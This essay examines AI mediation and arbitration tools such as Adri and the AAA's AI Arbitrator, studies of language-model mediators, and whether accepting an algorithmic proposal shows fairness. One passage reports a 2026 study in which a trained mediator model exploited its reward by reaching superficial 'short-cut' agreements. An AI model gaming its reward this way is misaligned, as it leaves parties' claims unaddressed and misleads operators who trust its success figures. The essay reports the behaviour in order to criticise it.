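Adri, Dyspute.ai's AI mediator, collects much more information than a blind-bidding site but does not predict what a court would do. Suppose the tenant and the landlord use it to resolve their dispute over the deposit.

The tenant and the landlord each start with a private chat with Adri, which asks what happened, when, which documents are relevant and what would settle the dispute. According to LawSites, a legal technology blog, the required questions are fixed, but the software words them to suit the dispute. The tenant can upload the letter in which she demanded 1,300 euros. Adri then summarizes each chat, the party corrects the summary, and each side receives the other's. This exchange alone may help, because the landlord might not have known that the tenant has dated photographs.

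Adri then writes the first proposal from the two chats. Renee Jackson, the founder, wants to spare people the contest over who has to make the first offer. The proposed figure gives them something to react to, though it may also influence what they consider reasonable.

Both parties then vote. Human mediators keep the answers to a mediator's proposal secret, but Adri shows each party the other's vote. Suppose it proposes 640 euros and the tenant accepts. The landlord would pay up to 705, but he votes no. He knows that she would take 640, while she only knows that he refused it. He can then offer her 600 directly through the platform and expect her to consider it. He risks little by refusing, because the process allows up to 15 proposals over seven days. Landlords with many tenants would probably learn this tactic sooner than a tenant with one deposit. Jackson told Mediation Magazine that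 the company is open with users about the visible votes.

A party can tell Adri in confidence why it voted to accept or reject the terms. The other party never sees this feedback, but the next proposal may reveal some of it. If the tenant confides that she needs the money this week, and the next proposal is a lower sum payable at once, the landlord can guess that she needs the money soon. Human mediators have the same difficulty when they carry offers between parties in separate rooms.

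The rounds continue with revised proposals from Adri, changes to earlier proposals or direct offers from the parties. If someone drafts an offer full of insults, Adri can rewrite it without the insults. Once the parties agree, the platform produces a settlement agreement for electronic signature and can process the payment.

Adri looks for overlap between what the two sides want. Jackson says it does no legal analysis and doesn't estimate how a case would turn out in a particular place, so it treats the 1,300 euros only as the tenant's demand. If she had asked for 800 because she thought she couldn't recover the rest, Adri would start from 800.

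Mediation providers have asked for a rough score of how strong a claim is, but Jackson is wary of building one. She told Mediation Magazine that people might take it as a guarantee and that language models tend to overestimate the strength of anyone's case. This is a good reason not to give people a bad estimate, but without any estimate, a tenant without a lawyer can compare 640 euros only with what she hoped for or has read elsewhere.

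Adri currently runs on two language models. The company instructs them to use only the case file and not to search the internet, which Jackson credits with preventing hallucinations. This restriction removes one source of error, though a model can still misread a document in the file. It also excludes useful information. If local law requires the landlord to prove the damage and neither party knows this, the file will not include that rule. The company also instructs the models to disregard demographic information, and an automatic check scores every proposal against quality criteria that Jackson and her co-founder wrote.

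Mediation providers have a dashboard that shows the private chats, the votes, the confidential feedback and whether the parties have signed. They also get a notice if someone has not responded for three days.

Some people will have chosen Adri before they have a dispute. LawSites reports that 9to5 Docs, which supplies legal agreements to start-ups, makes Dyspute.ai the default mediator in its contracts that have a dispute clause. If mediation fails, the case goes to arbitration with another company, New Era ADR.

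Jackson hoped to have a meaningful amount of data from pilot programmes by autumn 2026, and eventually to show that the platform works at least as well as a human mediator. In an earlier class exercise at the University of New Hampshire, seven groups of students used a human mediator and seven used an AI mediator for the same invented dispute. Many of the students preferred the AI, but their preference doesn't show which groups got better terms.

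### The American Arbitration Association's tools

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) has built software that, unlike Adri, analyses the legal merits of a case but does not propose terms for the parties to accept.

On 17 September 2025, the American Arbitration Association (AAA) announced in *AAA-ICDR to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025) that it would launch an AI Arbitrator that November, at first only for construction cases decided on documents alone. The developers trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards and had human arbitrators label examples. *AI Arbitration* (Gorer, 2026) explains that both parties must opt in and that the human arbitrator can reject the software's draft award altogether. The AAA expects such cases to finish 20–25% faster and cost 35–45% less. Gorer worries that arbitrators may drift into approving drafts instead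 of reasoning for themselves, but a person with the power to change the result must still look at it.

The Resolution Simulator, which the American Arbitration Association (2026) announced on 4 March, uses the same analysis without the human arbitrator. One party submits its material and receives a non-binding simulated decision. The AAA suggests using it to plan a negotiation or to see how an arbitrator might view the case. Its announcement mentions only construction disputes, while LawSites' *American Arbitration Association Launches Resolution Simulator, Expanding Its AI Arbitrator Tool* (2026) also includes commercial ones.

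According to the American Arbitration Association's *Resolution Simulator* page, the party using the Simulator has to supply the arguments for both sides and can adjust the key issues the software identifies. The result therefore depends on how well that party states its opponent's case. For example, a builder who leaves out the customer's best argument will get a forecast that is too favorable to the builder.

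The Simulator also gives its estimate to only one side. If a landlord had such a tool and it estimated that an arbitrator would award 1,300 euros, he would know that 640 was a bargain and would have no reason to tell the tenant. amica is fairer in this respect because it shows its suggested split to both partners.

### How language models do in tests

Four studies from 2024 to 2026 left out both parts of the obvious test of an algorithmic mediator. None had two people with a real dispute use the software, and none measured how close the agreed terms came to what a court would probably have awarded.

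Tan and colleagues wrote 50 short disputes of four messages each, about matters such as undelivered parcels and noisy dogs. GPT-4o, then a leading language model, and human volunteers each chose from 13 ways a mediator might intervene and wrote a message to the parties. Evaluators compared the results without knowing which came from the model. They preferred the model's choice of intervention in 22 disputes and the human's in 19, with 9 ties, so the model's choice was rated at least as good in 62% of cases and the human's in 56%. The model had a much clearer advantage in the messages. Evaluators rated its message better in 60% of cases and at least as good in 84%.

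The humans were co-authors of the study, and none had experience as a mediator. Losey adds in *Can AI Replace Human Mediators?* that none was a native speaker of English, the language of the experiment. They misunderstood the disputes more often than the model did. A professional mediator whom Losey consulted attributed this to their lack of training.

The results also depend on what the evaluators considered a good message. In one dispute, A wants B to take down a photograph of A from social media, and B refuses and makes fun of A. The human wrote that B must delete it because keeping it up without A's consent is illegal. The model suggested that B post a different picture that both of them would find funny. The evaluator preferred the model's message, and in general the evaluators marked messages down for assigning fault or proposing very specific solutions. This standard is reasonable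 for a facilitative mediator, but if A had a right to have the photograph removed, the model's message left that out.

Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, came closer to a real negotiation. They recruited 164 people online to play a seller in a dispute with a customer, played by GPT-4o, who says he received the wrong basketball jersey. The seller thinks the customer misread the listing, and each has posted a bad review of the other. The two could bargain over a refund, the reviews and apologies. Some sellers had no mediator, some had a human novice and some had an AI mediator. In the AI mediator, a small version of GPT-5 determined when to intervene and the full version wrote the message.

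| Mediator | Disputes | Ended without a deal |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 26 (47.3%) |
| None | 59 | 32 (54.2%) |
| Human novice | 50 | 29 (58.0%) |

The AI group did best, but differences of this size could easily arise by chance in groups this small (*p* = .53), so these results are not good evidence that the AI mediator produced more settlements than no mediator.

The AI suggested trades at 38% of its opportunities to intervene, compared with 7% for the human novices. In a typical message, the AI asked whether the parties would accept either a full refund if the buyer returned the jersey and paid the postage, or a partial refund with both reviews updated. The novices typically said only that both sides would have to compromise. Hale and Gratch think this makes language models closer to evaluative mediators, who suggest solutions, than to facilitative ones.

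Trades are most useful when the two sides care about different things. Before bargaining, each seller had spread 100 points over the issues, and the researchers used these points to score the deal. The AI's advantage over the human novices in joint gains seemed to grow as the two sides' priorities diverged, but the result fell just short of the usual significance threshold (*p* = .056). The effect was significant for the sellers' own points but not for the buyer's. Both kinds of mediator could see both sides' points, whereas a real platform has to ask people for their priorities and can't be sure they answer honestly.

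The AI mediator also seemed to calm people. Negative emotion in the sellers' messages fell from 0.24 before an intervention to 0.18 after it, on a scale from 0 to 1, and did not fall significantly in the other two groups. However, the ratings came from another language model, and they agreed moderately with human ratings for anger and hardly at all for fear or sadness.

The scoring could not show when an accepted proposal left a party worse off than having no settlement. A party got points for each issue on which it did well, and ending without a deal counted as zero, so no settlement could score below that. The score also did not depend on whether the seller had actually sent the wrong jersey.

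*Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) based its simulations on 330 real disputes from a database of China's Supreme People's Court, with language models playing both the parties and the mediator. In the standard setting, all parties accepted the final terms in 82% of cases. This fell to 11% when the researchers told every simulated party to compete hard, and rose to 97% when they told every party to put the others' interests first. The acceptance rate therefore depends heavily on how the researchers script the parties, so the 82% figure does not predict how often real people would accept.

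The accommodating parties were also no more satisfied than those in the standard setting (53 out of 100 compared with 55), although nearly all of them accepted. Chen and colleagues call this surface-level consensus. Simulated satisfaction is a doubtful measure, but people who give in to keep the peace could plausibly show the same pattern.

In this study, the best-performing model cited about 30% of the legal provisions that human experts had listed as applying to each dispute, or 36% with a legal search tool. In a separate comparison, legal experts reviewed 20 cases and in 95% of them saw no difference in legality between the simulated solution and one that other experts had reconstructed. These results are compatible because terms can be lawful without reflecting the law that applies. For example, the parties to a deposit dispute can lawfully settle for either 640 or 1,300 euros.

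In *ProMediConv*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) reconstructed dialogues from 972 cases in published books on Chinese mediation and tested several models, mostly small or old, on simulated parties. They also trained their own mediator, rewarding it according to how fully another language model judged the dispute to be resolved. It succeeded in 91% of test cases, compared with 86% for the best of the others, but scored 9% below the best model on a measure of how far the parties' attitudes shifted during the conversation. Any mediator trained to get agreement could likewise succeed more often while changing the parties' attitudes less.

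In some conversations, the mediator reached a superficial agreement without addressing all of the parties' claims. Wei and colleagues call this a "Short-cut Resolution" and attribute it to models exploiting the reward to finish early. Because these conversations were shorter and counted as successes, they scored better on the usual measures than longer ones that covered every claim. A company that adjusted its software to raise the share of proposals people accept could reward the same short cut without noticing.

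## What acceptance shows, and what it does not

A company that tunes its software to win more acceptances needs to know what an acceptance is worth. With an algorithmic mediator, acceptance is a party's agreement to specific terms after seeing them on the screen. It takes one click, and people may read several things into that click. They may conclude that the party

- prefers the proposal to its alternatives
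- understood the terms and what it was giving up
- was free to refuse
- thinks the terms are fair.

A party can accept a proposal without thinking it fair or understanding its consequences. A tenant who takes 640 euros for her 1,300-euro deposit may prefer the money to a lawsuit and still find the terms outrageous. Another tenant may think 640 euros is fair only because she doesn't know that a court would probably award more. A third may want the money without realizing that accepting it ends her claim to the rest.

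The tenant's click to accept is better evidence of a preference than of anything else on the list. But the preference depends on what she thought her alternatives were, and she may have been wrong.

### The argument from self-determination

Mediators usually justify settlements by party self-determination, the principle that the people in a dispute should decide how it ends. For a proposal that software wrote, the argument runs like this:

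1. Each party knows its own interests better than any outsider does, including what time, certainty and an end to the quarrel are worth to it.
2. Each party could have refused the proposal, and refusing would have left it no worse off than before.
3. Someone who takes the option they prefer, when they could have refused it, has made their own decision.
4. The settlement is therefore the parties' own, whoever or whatever drafted it, and an outsider who objects to the figure is substituting their own preferences.

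The gap between 640 and 1,300 euros does not refute this, because nobody is offering the tenant 1,300. If she turns down 640, she can sue, which is worth 575 euros to her on average but has a one-in-four chance of leaving her with no deposit and 400 euros out of pocket. If a regulator banned deposit settlements below 1,000 euros, there would be no deal, because the landlord will pay at most 705. The ban would cost the tenant 65 euros on average if she went to court, and the whole 640 if she did not.

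The argument is even stronger where court was never a realistic option. In *e-Nudging Justice*, an article about the design of online courts, Sela (2019) notes that the first online systems handled shopping disputes that nobody could feasibly resolve in person, in or out of court. A buyer with a 30-euro complaint against a seller in another country has no realistic way to get a judgment, so it isn't much use to point out that an algorithmic settlement gives the buyer less than a judgment would.

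Still, each premise needs some qualification. The first is right about the tenant's interests, but her choice also depends on her chances in court, which she is no expert at judging. Suppose she puts her chance of winning at 40% when it is actually 75%. A lawsuit then seems worth 0.4 × 1,300 − 400 = 120 euros, and she would gladly accept 150, even though what she wants hasn't changed. Sela cites a study in which non-lawyers could not process what they found on legal websites as fully as lawyers did, so people without lawyers probably often make this kind of mistake.

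They may not notice, either. The Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia, an online tribunal for small claims and some property disputes, surveyed its users in 2018. Sela reports that 81% felt the tribunal had treated them fairly, while nearly a third said the process was not easy to understand or use. Because these percentages total more than 100, at least a tenth of respondents must have given both answers. Nearly a quarter felt that the tribunal had not given them the information they needed to prepare.

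The second premise depends on which baseline we use. Refusing 640 euros leaves the tenant where she was after the landlord kept her money. From that position, 640 is a gain of 65 euros over suing, but it is 660 less than he owes her. The landlord put her in that position, and he can make it worse. If he ignores her letters until suing would cost her 100 euros more, the midpoint falls by 50, so he saves 50 euros by being difficult even though she is as free to refuse as before.

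Courts sometimes add their own pressure. Hensler's *Suppose It's Not True* describes American courts that order litigants to mediate and impose sanctions on those who refuse. Litigants must take part but can still reject the terms, though by then a party who wanted a judge has spent time, and perhaps money, on mediation.

Whether the result is the tenant's own decision depends on how much we expect of a decision. Sela argues that self-determination in dispute resolution requires more than free will and informed consent. Following the legal scholar Nancy Welsh, she includes taking part directly, working out one's own interests, helping to create the options and controlling the final outcome. A tenant who uses Adri can do some of each, since she tells her own story and can propose changes to the terms, but a tenant who sees one figure with two buttons under it has only a veto over the outcome.

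People seem to care about this difference. *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (Lee, Jain and colleagues, 2019) reports a laboratory study of software that divides goods among people. Making the software's standards clear did not by itself make the division seem fairer. Explaining the outcome made it seem fairer in some cases and less fair in others. The division consistently seemed fairer when people could redistribute the goods themselves.

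Much of the self-determination argument still holds. The tenant's acceptance is a strong reason for outsiders not to block the deal, because she probably knows better than they do whether she would rather have 640 euros now. But it is weak evidence that her claim was worth 640 euros, or that anyone had considered what it was worth.

### How a proposal influences the person judging it

To judge a proposal independently, the tenant needs a view of her case before she reads it, and many people don't have one. When people lack information about their options, their estimates drift toward whatever value they start from, which psychologists call anchoring. If 640 is the first figure she sees from an apparently neutral source, it can shape her idea of a reasonable settlement, which she will then use to judge the 640.

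Sela describes several ways a screen can do this. The ends of a slider and its starting position work as anchors, so a bar that runs from zero to the sum claimed, like Smartsettle ONE's, may influence what people bid. A text box that already contains a number may have a similar effect. People also tend to stick with an option the designer has preselected.

Even an option's position on the screen can affect whether people choose it. Sela describes an experiment by Elena Reutskaja and colleagues in which people ranked snacks and then had a limited time to pick one from a grid. In a grid of nine, they were 60% more likely to choose the middle snack, whatever it was. They chose their favorite 91% of the time when it was in the middle, but found it only about 30% of the time when their least favorite was there.

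Choosing a snack in a hurry is very different from settling a lawsuit, and Sela says that researchers still have to test such effects in online courts. But there are reasons to expect them. Nudges, meaning design choices that steer people without removing any option, work best on decisions that are difficult and rare and bring no prompt feedback. Settling a deposit dispute is a good example. The tenant will never find out what the judge would have awarded, so she can't learn from a bad settlement. Sela also cites research finding that people make particularly bad financial decisions on computers, and even worse ones on smartphones.

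Designers can't avoid the problem by trying not to influence users, because every screen has to put something first. Sela wants designers to encourage deliberation instead. In one study, shoppers compared computers on more features when the screen showed the models side by side rather than one above the other. A platform could likewise show the money, delay and risk of a settlement beside those of a court claim.

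Little direct evidence shows what parties do on these platforms. Sela's own experiments measured how fair people found a process, not what they chose. A disputant can find the process fair and still reject the terms, or resent the process and accept them. *Can computers be fair?* (Sela, 2018) reports the experiment closest to algorithmic mediation. Participants went through mediation or arbitration in an e-commerce dispute process and were told that the neutral was either a person or software. This design can separate people's reaction to the word "software" from their reaction to what the software does. In her 2019 article, Sela still described the effects of ODR on behavior as understudied.

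Newer experiments on AI advice do measure what people choose, though not in disputes. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, even over one's own intuition or reasoning. They ran three experiments with 1,372 participants and, according to Wharton Executive Education (2026), nearly 10,000 trials. Participants answered a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer, and could consult an AI assistant. The researchers controlled whether the assistant gave the right answer.

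*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the results, which show that accurate advice improved people's answers, while faulty advice made them worse than the answers of people with no AI. Consulting the assistant also made people more confident, even when it led them to a wrong answer. Misplaced confidence could harm the tenant more than the wrong figure itself, because a tenant who feels sure about 640 euros has little reason to call a tenants' advice line.

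These were puzzles with one right answer and no opponent. People may be more careful with their own money, especially in a dispute with somebody they are angry with. But a participant could check a puzzle answer with a minute's thought, and the tenant can't check the figure of 640 euros that way.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found the effect in its title even when the advice was wrong and people had an incentive to be accurate. The researchers designed the questions so that the AI was almost always wrong, so the effect may differ with a more reliable system. People settling a dispute often don't know whether a figure is fair, but a screen with only "accept" and "reject" gives them no way to say so. A tenant who has no idea and accepts because the software seems reliable looks the same in the platform's records as one who has thought it through.

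According to a review of earlier work in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), explanations prevent blind acceptance only if they make checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. A message that the software has considered all the evidence would probably not help the tenant, but a link to a rule requiring the landlord to prove the damage, if local law has one, would give her something to check.

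### People who distrust software, and people who trust their own

Other evidence suggests that people are wary of software in legal matters. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia ran two experiments in which Americans read about a legal proceeding, such as a consumer arbitration or a bail decision, with either a human or an AI in charge. Participants rated the human proceedings as fairer. The gap narrowed when the AI held a hearing or gave a decision that people could understand.

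The AI in these stories was a judge. Distrust could affect an algorithmic mediator more directly, because a party who distrusts it can say no. But distrust offers little protection against bad terms. The fairness gap seemed to come mainly from doubts about the AI's accuracy and thoroughness, so it may shrink as software gets a better reputation. And if a hearing before an AI makes the process feel fairer, a long private chat with Adri might do the same. The tenant could feel that the software had weighed her case when it had only looked for overlap between the two sides.

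People also seem to dislike mediating by text. In *Justice via chat?*, Wolfs, Shestowsky and Goldfarb (2024) asked participants to read two cases and rank three ways of holding a mediation, then rank them again after learning what an imaginary lawyer recommended. Participants generally disliked text-based mediation. The lawyer's recommendation swayed them, but less when it was for text. The legal scholar Jean Sternlight thinks a trusted person is more likely than a computer to persuade someone to give up an unreasonable position, according to a summary from the Resolution Systems Institute.

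In 2026, American lawyers were complaining that AI makes clients harder to satisfy. Law360 reports that clients arrive with inaccurate or irrelevant case law and second-guess their own lawyers more often, which makes settling harder. This could affect many disputes. In a survey by Clio, a legal software company, nearly one in four American adults had used AI to answer a legal question, and 46% said they would ask AI before contacting a lawyer (cited in Davies, 2026). Davies, a lawyer, writes in *Sending your lawyer AI research could increase your legal bill* that clients sometimes send 20 pages of AI research with a single question. Davies also points out that a correct answer can mislead. A business owner who asks whether a late delivery lets her cancel a contract may get the right clause from a chatbot, but a lawyer would also ask what she told the supplier when she heard about the delay.

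These reports don't include a count of failed settlements, and lawyers have their own reasons to prefer clients who don't argue. Some of the clients may have been right to hold out.

Such a refusal does not prove independent judgment. If the tenant's own chatbot makes her too sure of winning, she will refuse 640. If the platform's software then persuades her that 640 is reasonable, she may accept it. She could be deferring to software both times, and the outcome would depend on which program she consulted last.

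### Four hard cases

Two companies, each with a lawyer, disagree about a late delivery of machine parts. Software proposes that the supplier pay 80,000 euros, and both accept. This is close to the situation the self-determination argument assumes, because both sides can estimate what a court would award and can refuse without serious hardship. Either side can accept the figure without thinking it fair. The buyer might take less than it is owed because it needs the same supplier next year, and no outsider could have judged how much that relationship was worth to it.

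The remaining doubts are about the people who decide for the companies. Clients listen to their lawyers, as Wolfs and colleagues found, and a lawyer may be eager to close the case. A manager may also prefer a figure from neutral software to one they negotiated, because it is easier to defend to the board. But these are ordinary risks of letting others act for you, and they would also arise with a human mediator's proposal.

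The tenant has no lawyer. In a harder version of her case, the proposal expires at midnight on Friday, and on Monday she has to pay the deposit on her next flat. If refusing the proposal means missing that payment, and missing it would cost her 300 euros, the least she will accept falls from 575 euros to 275. She would then accept a proposal of 300 euros, preferring it to her alternatives, and she might understand it fully.

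Whether she was free to refuse depends partly on who set the deadline. She has to pay on Monday whatever the platform does, so a quick settlement helps her. But the platform chose the Friday deadline. If it had kept the proposal open for another two weeks, she might have borrowed the money and taken advice. A deadline whose only purpose is to get more people to accept removes that chance without benefiting her.

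Other deadlines are harmless. The Resolution Systems Institute describes an online mediation scheme for divorcing Dutch couples in which each party had to respond to the other within 48 hours. A party can meet this kind of deadline by refusing, so it keeps the talks moving without pressuring anyone to accept.

The marketplace user is harder to classify because she accepted the terms of service by ticking a box when she opened her account, years before a parcel went missing. If those terms only require her to try the marketplace's software first, each proposal still needs her agreement, and her acceptance has the same significance as any other party's. The start-ups whose contracts name Adri as the default mediator are in roughly this position.

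But if the terms make the software's figure binding, or treat three days of silence as a yes, there is no accepted proposal in the sense used so far. She ticked the box before there was a dispute or a figure, so the tick can't show that she prefers 20 euros now to a claim for 50. If the figure binds her whatever she thinks of it, the process is closer to adjudication, like the last stage at eBay. If silence counts as a yes, the platform will count people who never opened the message as having accepted.

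Blind bidding lies somewhere between these arrangements, because the parties accept only the formula in advance and enter their own figures once they know what the dispute is about.

Suppose the tenant and the landlord each have a software agent that can accept a proposal without their reading it. She told hers to accept 575 euros or more, he told his to pay at most 705, and the agents accept 640. Half of this arrangement already exists, since insurers can let Smartsettle ONE run their side automatically. With instructions this specific, the acceptance shows that 640 is within limits both people set, which is almost as much as two clicks would show. But the tenant makes her decision when she writes the instruction. If she had typed 120 because she underestimated her chances, her agent would accept a proposal of 150 before she could see it and reconsider.

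If the tenant only told her agent to settle on reasonable terms, software determined what was reasonable, and no person compared the terms with anything. If the two agents and the mediator also run on the same language model, their agreement is weak evidence that the terms are reasonable, because all three could make the same mistake about the case. The agent could ask the tenant to confirm before it accepts, which would bring back a human decision. But she would be reading an AI's recommendation of an AI's proposal, and Shaw and Nave's results give some reason to doubt that she would check it closely.

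### What an acceptance rate leaves out

Platforms can easily count acceptances, but the acceptance rate depends on people's alternatives as much as on the proposals. Even a rate of 80% or 90% therefore doesn't prove that the proposals are good.

Suppose 800 tenants have landlords who owe them 1,300 euros each. Each tenant has a 75% chance of winning in court, but the cost of suing varies evenly among them from 0 to 800 euros. A tenant accepts any proposal of at least 975 euros minus her own cost of suing. For simplicity, assume the landlords are certain they will be sued if they don't settle and will therefore pay up to 1,175 euros.

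| Proposal | Tenants' cost of suing | Tenants who accept |
|---|---|---|
| 640 euros | 0 to 800 euros | 465 (58%) |
| 840 euros | 0 to 800 euros | 665 (83%) |
| 640 euros | 200 to 1,000 euros | 665 (83%) |

The platform can raise its acceptance rate from 58% to 83% by proposing 200 euros more for every tenant. The rate rises by exactly the same amount if the proposals stay the same but suing becomes 200 euros more expensive, so no one can tell from the 83% alone which of these happened.

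Someone who knew the alternatives could learn much more. The original tenant accepts 640 euros only if 75% of the likely award, minus 400, is no more than 640, which means the award is at most 1,387. By the landlord's estimates, he pays 640 only if the award is at least 1,156. If both accepted, that person could therefore infer that the legal benchmark is between 1,156 and 1,387 euros.

But this calculation requires both sides' costs, the chance that she wins and his guess about whether she will sue. The platform can't observe any of these directly, and without them it can infer very little from the clicks. A landlord who faced 1,100 euros in legal costs and put the chance of a lawsuit at 60% would pay 640 euros even if he owed nothing.

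The rate also depends on what the platform counts. Adri allows up to 15 proposals in a dispute. If each had a one-in-five chance of being accepted by both sides, about 96% of disputes would end in a settlement even though the parties turned down 80% of the proposals. In practice the rounds affect each other, partly because Adri shows each side the other's vote. The figures can also leave out people who give up early. If 1,000 tenants start the process, 300 get as far as a proposal and 240 accept, the platform could report a rate of 80% or 24%.

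Satisfaction surveys don't settle what acceptance shows. In the Dutch divorce scheme, which used a human mediator, participants filled in an evaluation after they had resolved every issue and before the agreement became final. The Resolution Systems Institute reports that even these participants rated the procedure as fairer (4.27 out of 5) than the outcome (3.91), and rated the outcome's transparency at 3.0. Because of that timing, the averages probably leave out couples whose talks failed.

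A low acceptance rate doesn't prove that proposals are bad, either. If software proposed 1,300 euros, the likely court award, in every case like the original tenant's, the acceptance rate would be zero because the landlord will pay no more than 705 euros.

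## How an accepted proposal binds, and what it lacks beside a judgment

Once the tenant and the landlord have both clicked "accept", the tenant has given up a claim for which a court would probably have awarded her 1,300 euros, and the landlord has promised to pay her 640. Either of them may find this agreement almost as hard to reopen as a court judgment. A judgment is hard to reopen partly because a judge has already heard the evidence and applied the law, but nobody has done that here.

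### Judgment, award and accepted proposal

Details vary from country to country, but the usual differences are these:

| | Judgment | Arbitral award | Accepted proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-finding | A judge or jury decides disputed facts from evidence | An arbitrator does the same | Nobody has to decide them |
| Application of law | Required | Required, unless the parties agree on another standard | The terms only have to be lawful |
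| Reasons | Usual, sometimes brief | Usual, unless the parties waive them | Not required |
| Publicity | Usually public | Usually private | Usually private |
| Precedent | Higher courts' rulings can guide or bind later courts | Not binding on later cases | None |
| Appeal | Often available, sometimes only with permission | Rarely available on the merits | None |
| Enforcement | Directly, through the court's officers | Through a court, in most countries | By suing for breach of contract, unless converted into an order |
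| Grounds for undoing it | Appeal, or serious faults such as fraud | Narrow faults, such as denying a party a hearing | Contract defences, such as misrepresentation |

Few small claims get everything the table lists under "judgment". In *Whose Dispute Is It Anyway?*, Menkel-Meadow (1995) faults critics of settlement for "litigation romanticism", by which she means untested assumptions about what courts do. If a defendant never replies, a court can often enter judgment without weighing any evidence. A small-claims judge may hear a case in half an hour and explain the result in a few sentences.

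But if the claim depends on who scratched the floor, and the tenant and the landlord disagree, even a hurried judge has to decide who did it, while an algorithmic mediator doesn't. Software such as Adri may take her photographs into account, but if it misreads or ignores them, the accepted proposal is normally just as binding.

### Fiss's argument against settlement

The best-known argument that these differences matter is Fiss's *Against Settlement* (1984). Fiss, a Yale law professor, wrote it when American judges and educators were promoting settlement as a cheaper way to reach the same result. He thought they pictured a lawsuit as a quarrel between two neighbours of roughly equal strength, and he disputed four assumptions behind that picture.

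1. Supporters assume that a settlement reflects what both sides expect a court to decide. Fiss replied that it also reflects what each side can afford. A poorer party may not have the information to predict the result, may need the money at once, or may be unable to pay for a lawsuit. A judge can correct a little of this by asking questions or calling witnesses, whereas bargaining accepts the inequality.
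2. They assume that whoever agrees is entitled to agree. But a lawyer, an insurer or a chief executive may settle for reasons of their own, and a group such as the inmates of a prison may have no procedure for consenting at all.
3. They assume that the matter is over once someone has declared who is right. In custody or school desegregation cases, the parties may return to court for years. If they settled at the start, the judge has no findings to work from when one of them asks to change the terms.
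4. They assume that courts exist to make peace between the parties. For Fiss, judges are public officials whose job is to interpret the law and give it force, and a settlement takes away the occasion to do so.

He thought courts should stop promoting settlement because it benefits society less than it appears to, but he did not want to force anyone to litigate.

The first of these points fits the deposit dispute well. If the landlord is certain that the tenant will sue, the midpoint is 875 euros. If suing also cost the tenant nothing, her minimum would rise from 575 to 975 euros and the midpoint to 1,075. Her 400 euros of costs therefore reduce the settlement by 200 euros, even though she never spends them. Fiss thought a defendant could deduct the plaintiff's full costs from the offer, but a midpoint rule deducts half.

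Fiss's other points apply less well to deposit disputes. The tenant speaks for herself, and a single payment needs no judge to supervise it. Supporters of settlement could answer that he was thinking about civil rights cases and that deposits are different. Fiss expected this reply and rejected the idea of two tracks, one for settlement and one for judgment. He argued that the trouble comes from things like the parties' wealth, and that nobody can tell from the subject of a dispute whether wealth will distort it.

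### The replies to Fiss

The title of Fiss's article, "Against Settlement", baffled people who equate settlement with agreement. *Three Things To Be Against* (2010) says they might have wondered whether the next article would be "Against Autonomy". Menkel-Meadow, who had worked as a mediator and arbitrator, replied in more detail. She defended settlement only "in some cases", and several of her arguments depend on what the mediator does.

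She argues that settling need not mean giving something up. People who want different things can trade, one taking the cake and the other the icing, while courts mostly declare a winner and award money. Drawing on the legal scholar John Coons, she adds that when the facts are truly uncertain, a result in between may be more just than all or nothing. This is a good argument for some compromises, but not for 640 euros. If a court divided the deposit according to the tenant's 75% chance of proving her case, it would award her 975 euros. The further discount to 640 comes from the cost of suing and the landlord's hope that she won't.

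On inequality, Menkel-Meadow points out that money buys advantages at trial too, and that the mediation literature openly discusses how a mediator should deal with a power imbalance. But a mediator has to notice the imbalance first. Blind-bidding software receives only the two bids, so it cannot detect, for example, that one bidder is about to lose a flat.

She also answers the charge that settlements ignore the law, arguing that either party can refuse and go to court, so parties always negotiate with the likely legal result in mind. In a footnote she concedes that this assumes the parties know that result and can afford to pursue it, which she calls "very big assumptions". They may well hold for two companies with lawyers, but not for a tenant who has never heard of the 1,300-euro benchmark.

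### One algorithm and thousands of settlements

Fiss objected to settlement on "a wholesale and indiscriminate basis". In 1984, many different lawyers and judges handled even wholesale settlement, and their mistakes partly cancelled out, whereas an algorithmic mediator can make the same mistake every time.

Suppose the software wrongly assumes that tenants must prove they left the flat clean, and therefore proposes 100 euros too little in 10,000 disputes. The tenants lose a million euros in total, but none loses enough to justify hiring a lawyer. If a judge made this mistake, one tenant's successful appeal could correct the rule for later cases. But each accepted proposal is a separate contract, so if one tenant gets out of hers, the others are still bound.

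In an American class action, where a few people sue on behalf of many, a judge has to approve any settlement. Fiss had doubts about this check as well, since the judge compares the settlement with an imaginary judgment when both sides want to defend the deal. Ten thousand accepted proposals don't normally get even that much review, because each tenant agreed for herself.

Critics also worry that settlements produce no precedents. Menkel-Meadow replied that lawyers bargain with existing precedents in mind and use settlement amounts reported by commercial publishers as a guide. On a platform, only the operator can see all the settlements. A landlord with 200 flats sees enough of them to learn the going rate, while a tenant sees one. The software's usual proposals may then work like precedents known only to repeat users.

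Menkel-Meadow mediated car accident cases in Los Angeles for two months and noticed that even these can raise public questions. The parties were constantly negotiating what counts as careful driving, and she came to agree with Fiss more than before. Deposit disputes raise a similar question about what counts as ordinary wear. If software settles nearly all of these disputes, courts will rarely answer that question, and a model that predicts court awards will have fewer recent judgments to learn from.

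This loss is easy to exaggerate, because most people with a small claim would never have gone to court. They would have bargained privately or dropped the claim, and neither creates a precedent. Having a single operator can even help, because an operator that finds the mistake about cleaning can correct it for every later tenant, which nobody could do across thousands of separate mediators. Earlier tenants would still be bound by what they accepted.

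### Contract and release

An accepted proposal binds the parties first of all as an ordinary contract. The landlord promises to pay 640 euros, and the tenant promises to drop her claim. The wording of her promise, called a release, can matter as much as the amount. If she releases "any claim for the return of the deposit", she can still ask for compensation because the heating failed in January. If she releases "all claims arising from the tenancy", she probably can't. Someone who looks only at the amount on the screen may miss the difference.

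According to a factsheet from the Singapore Ministry of Law, mediated agreements traditionally bound the parties only as contracts, so nobody could enforce them directly like a judgment or an award. If the landlord doesn't pay, the tenant has to sue him for breaking the agreement. This is easier than the original case because she only has to prove the agreement, not the condition of the flat. But she may now be able to claim only 640 euros. Whether she can go back to claiming 1,300 depends on whether her release took effect when she clicked or only once he paid. A carefully written agreement would specify this.

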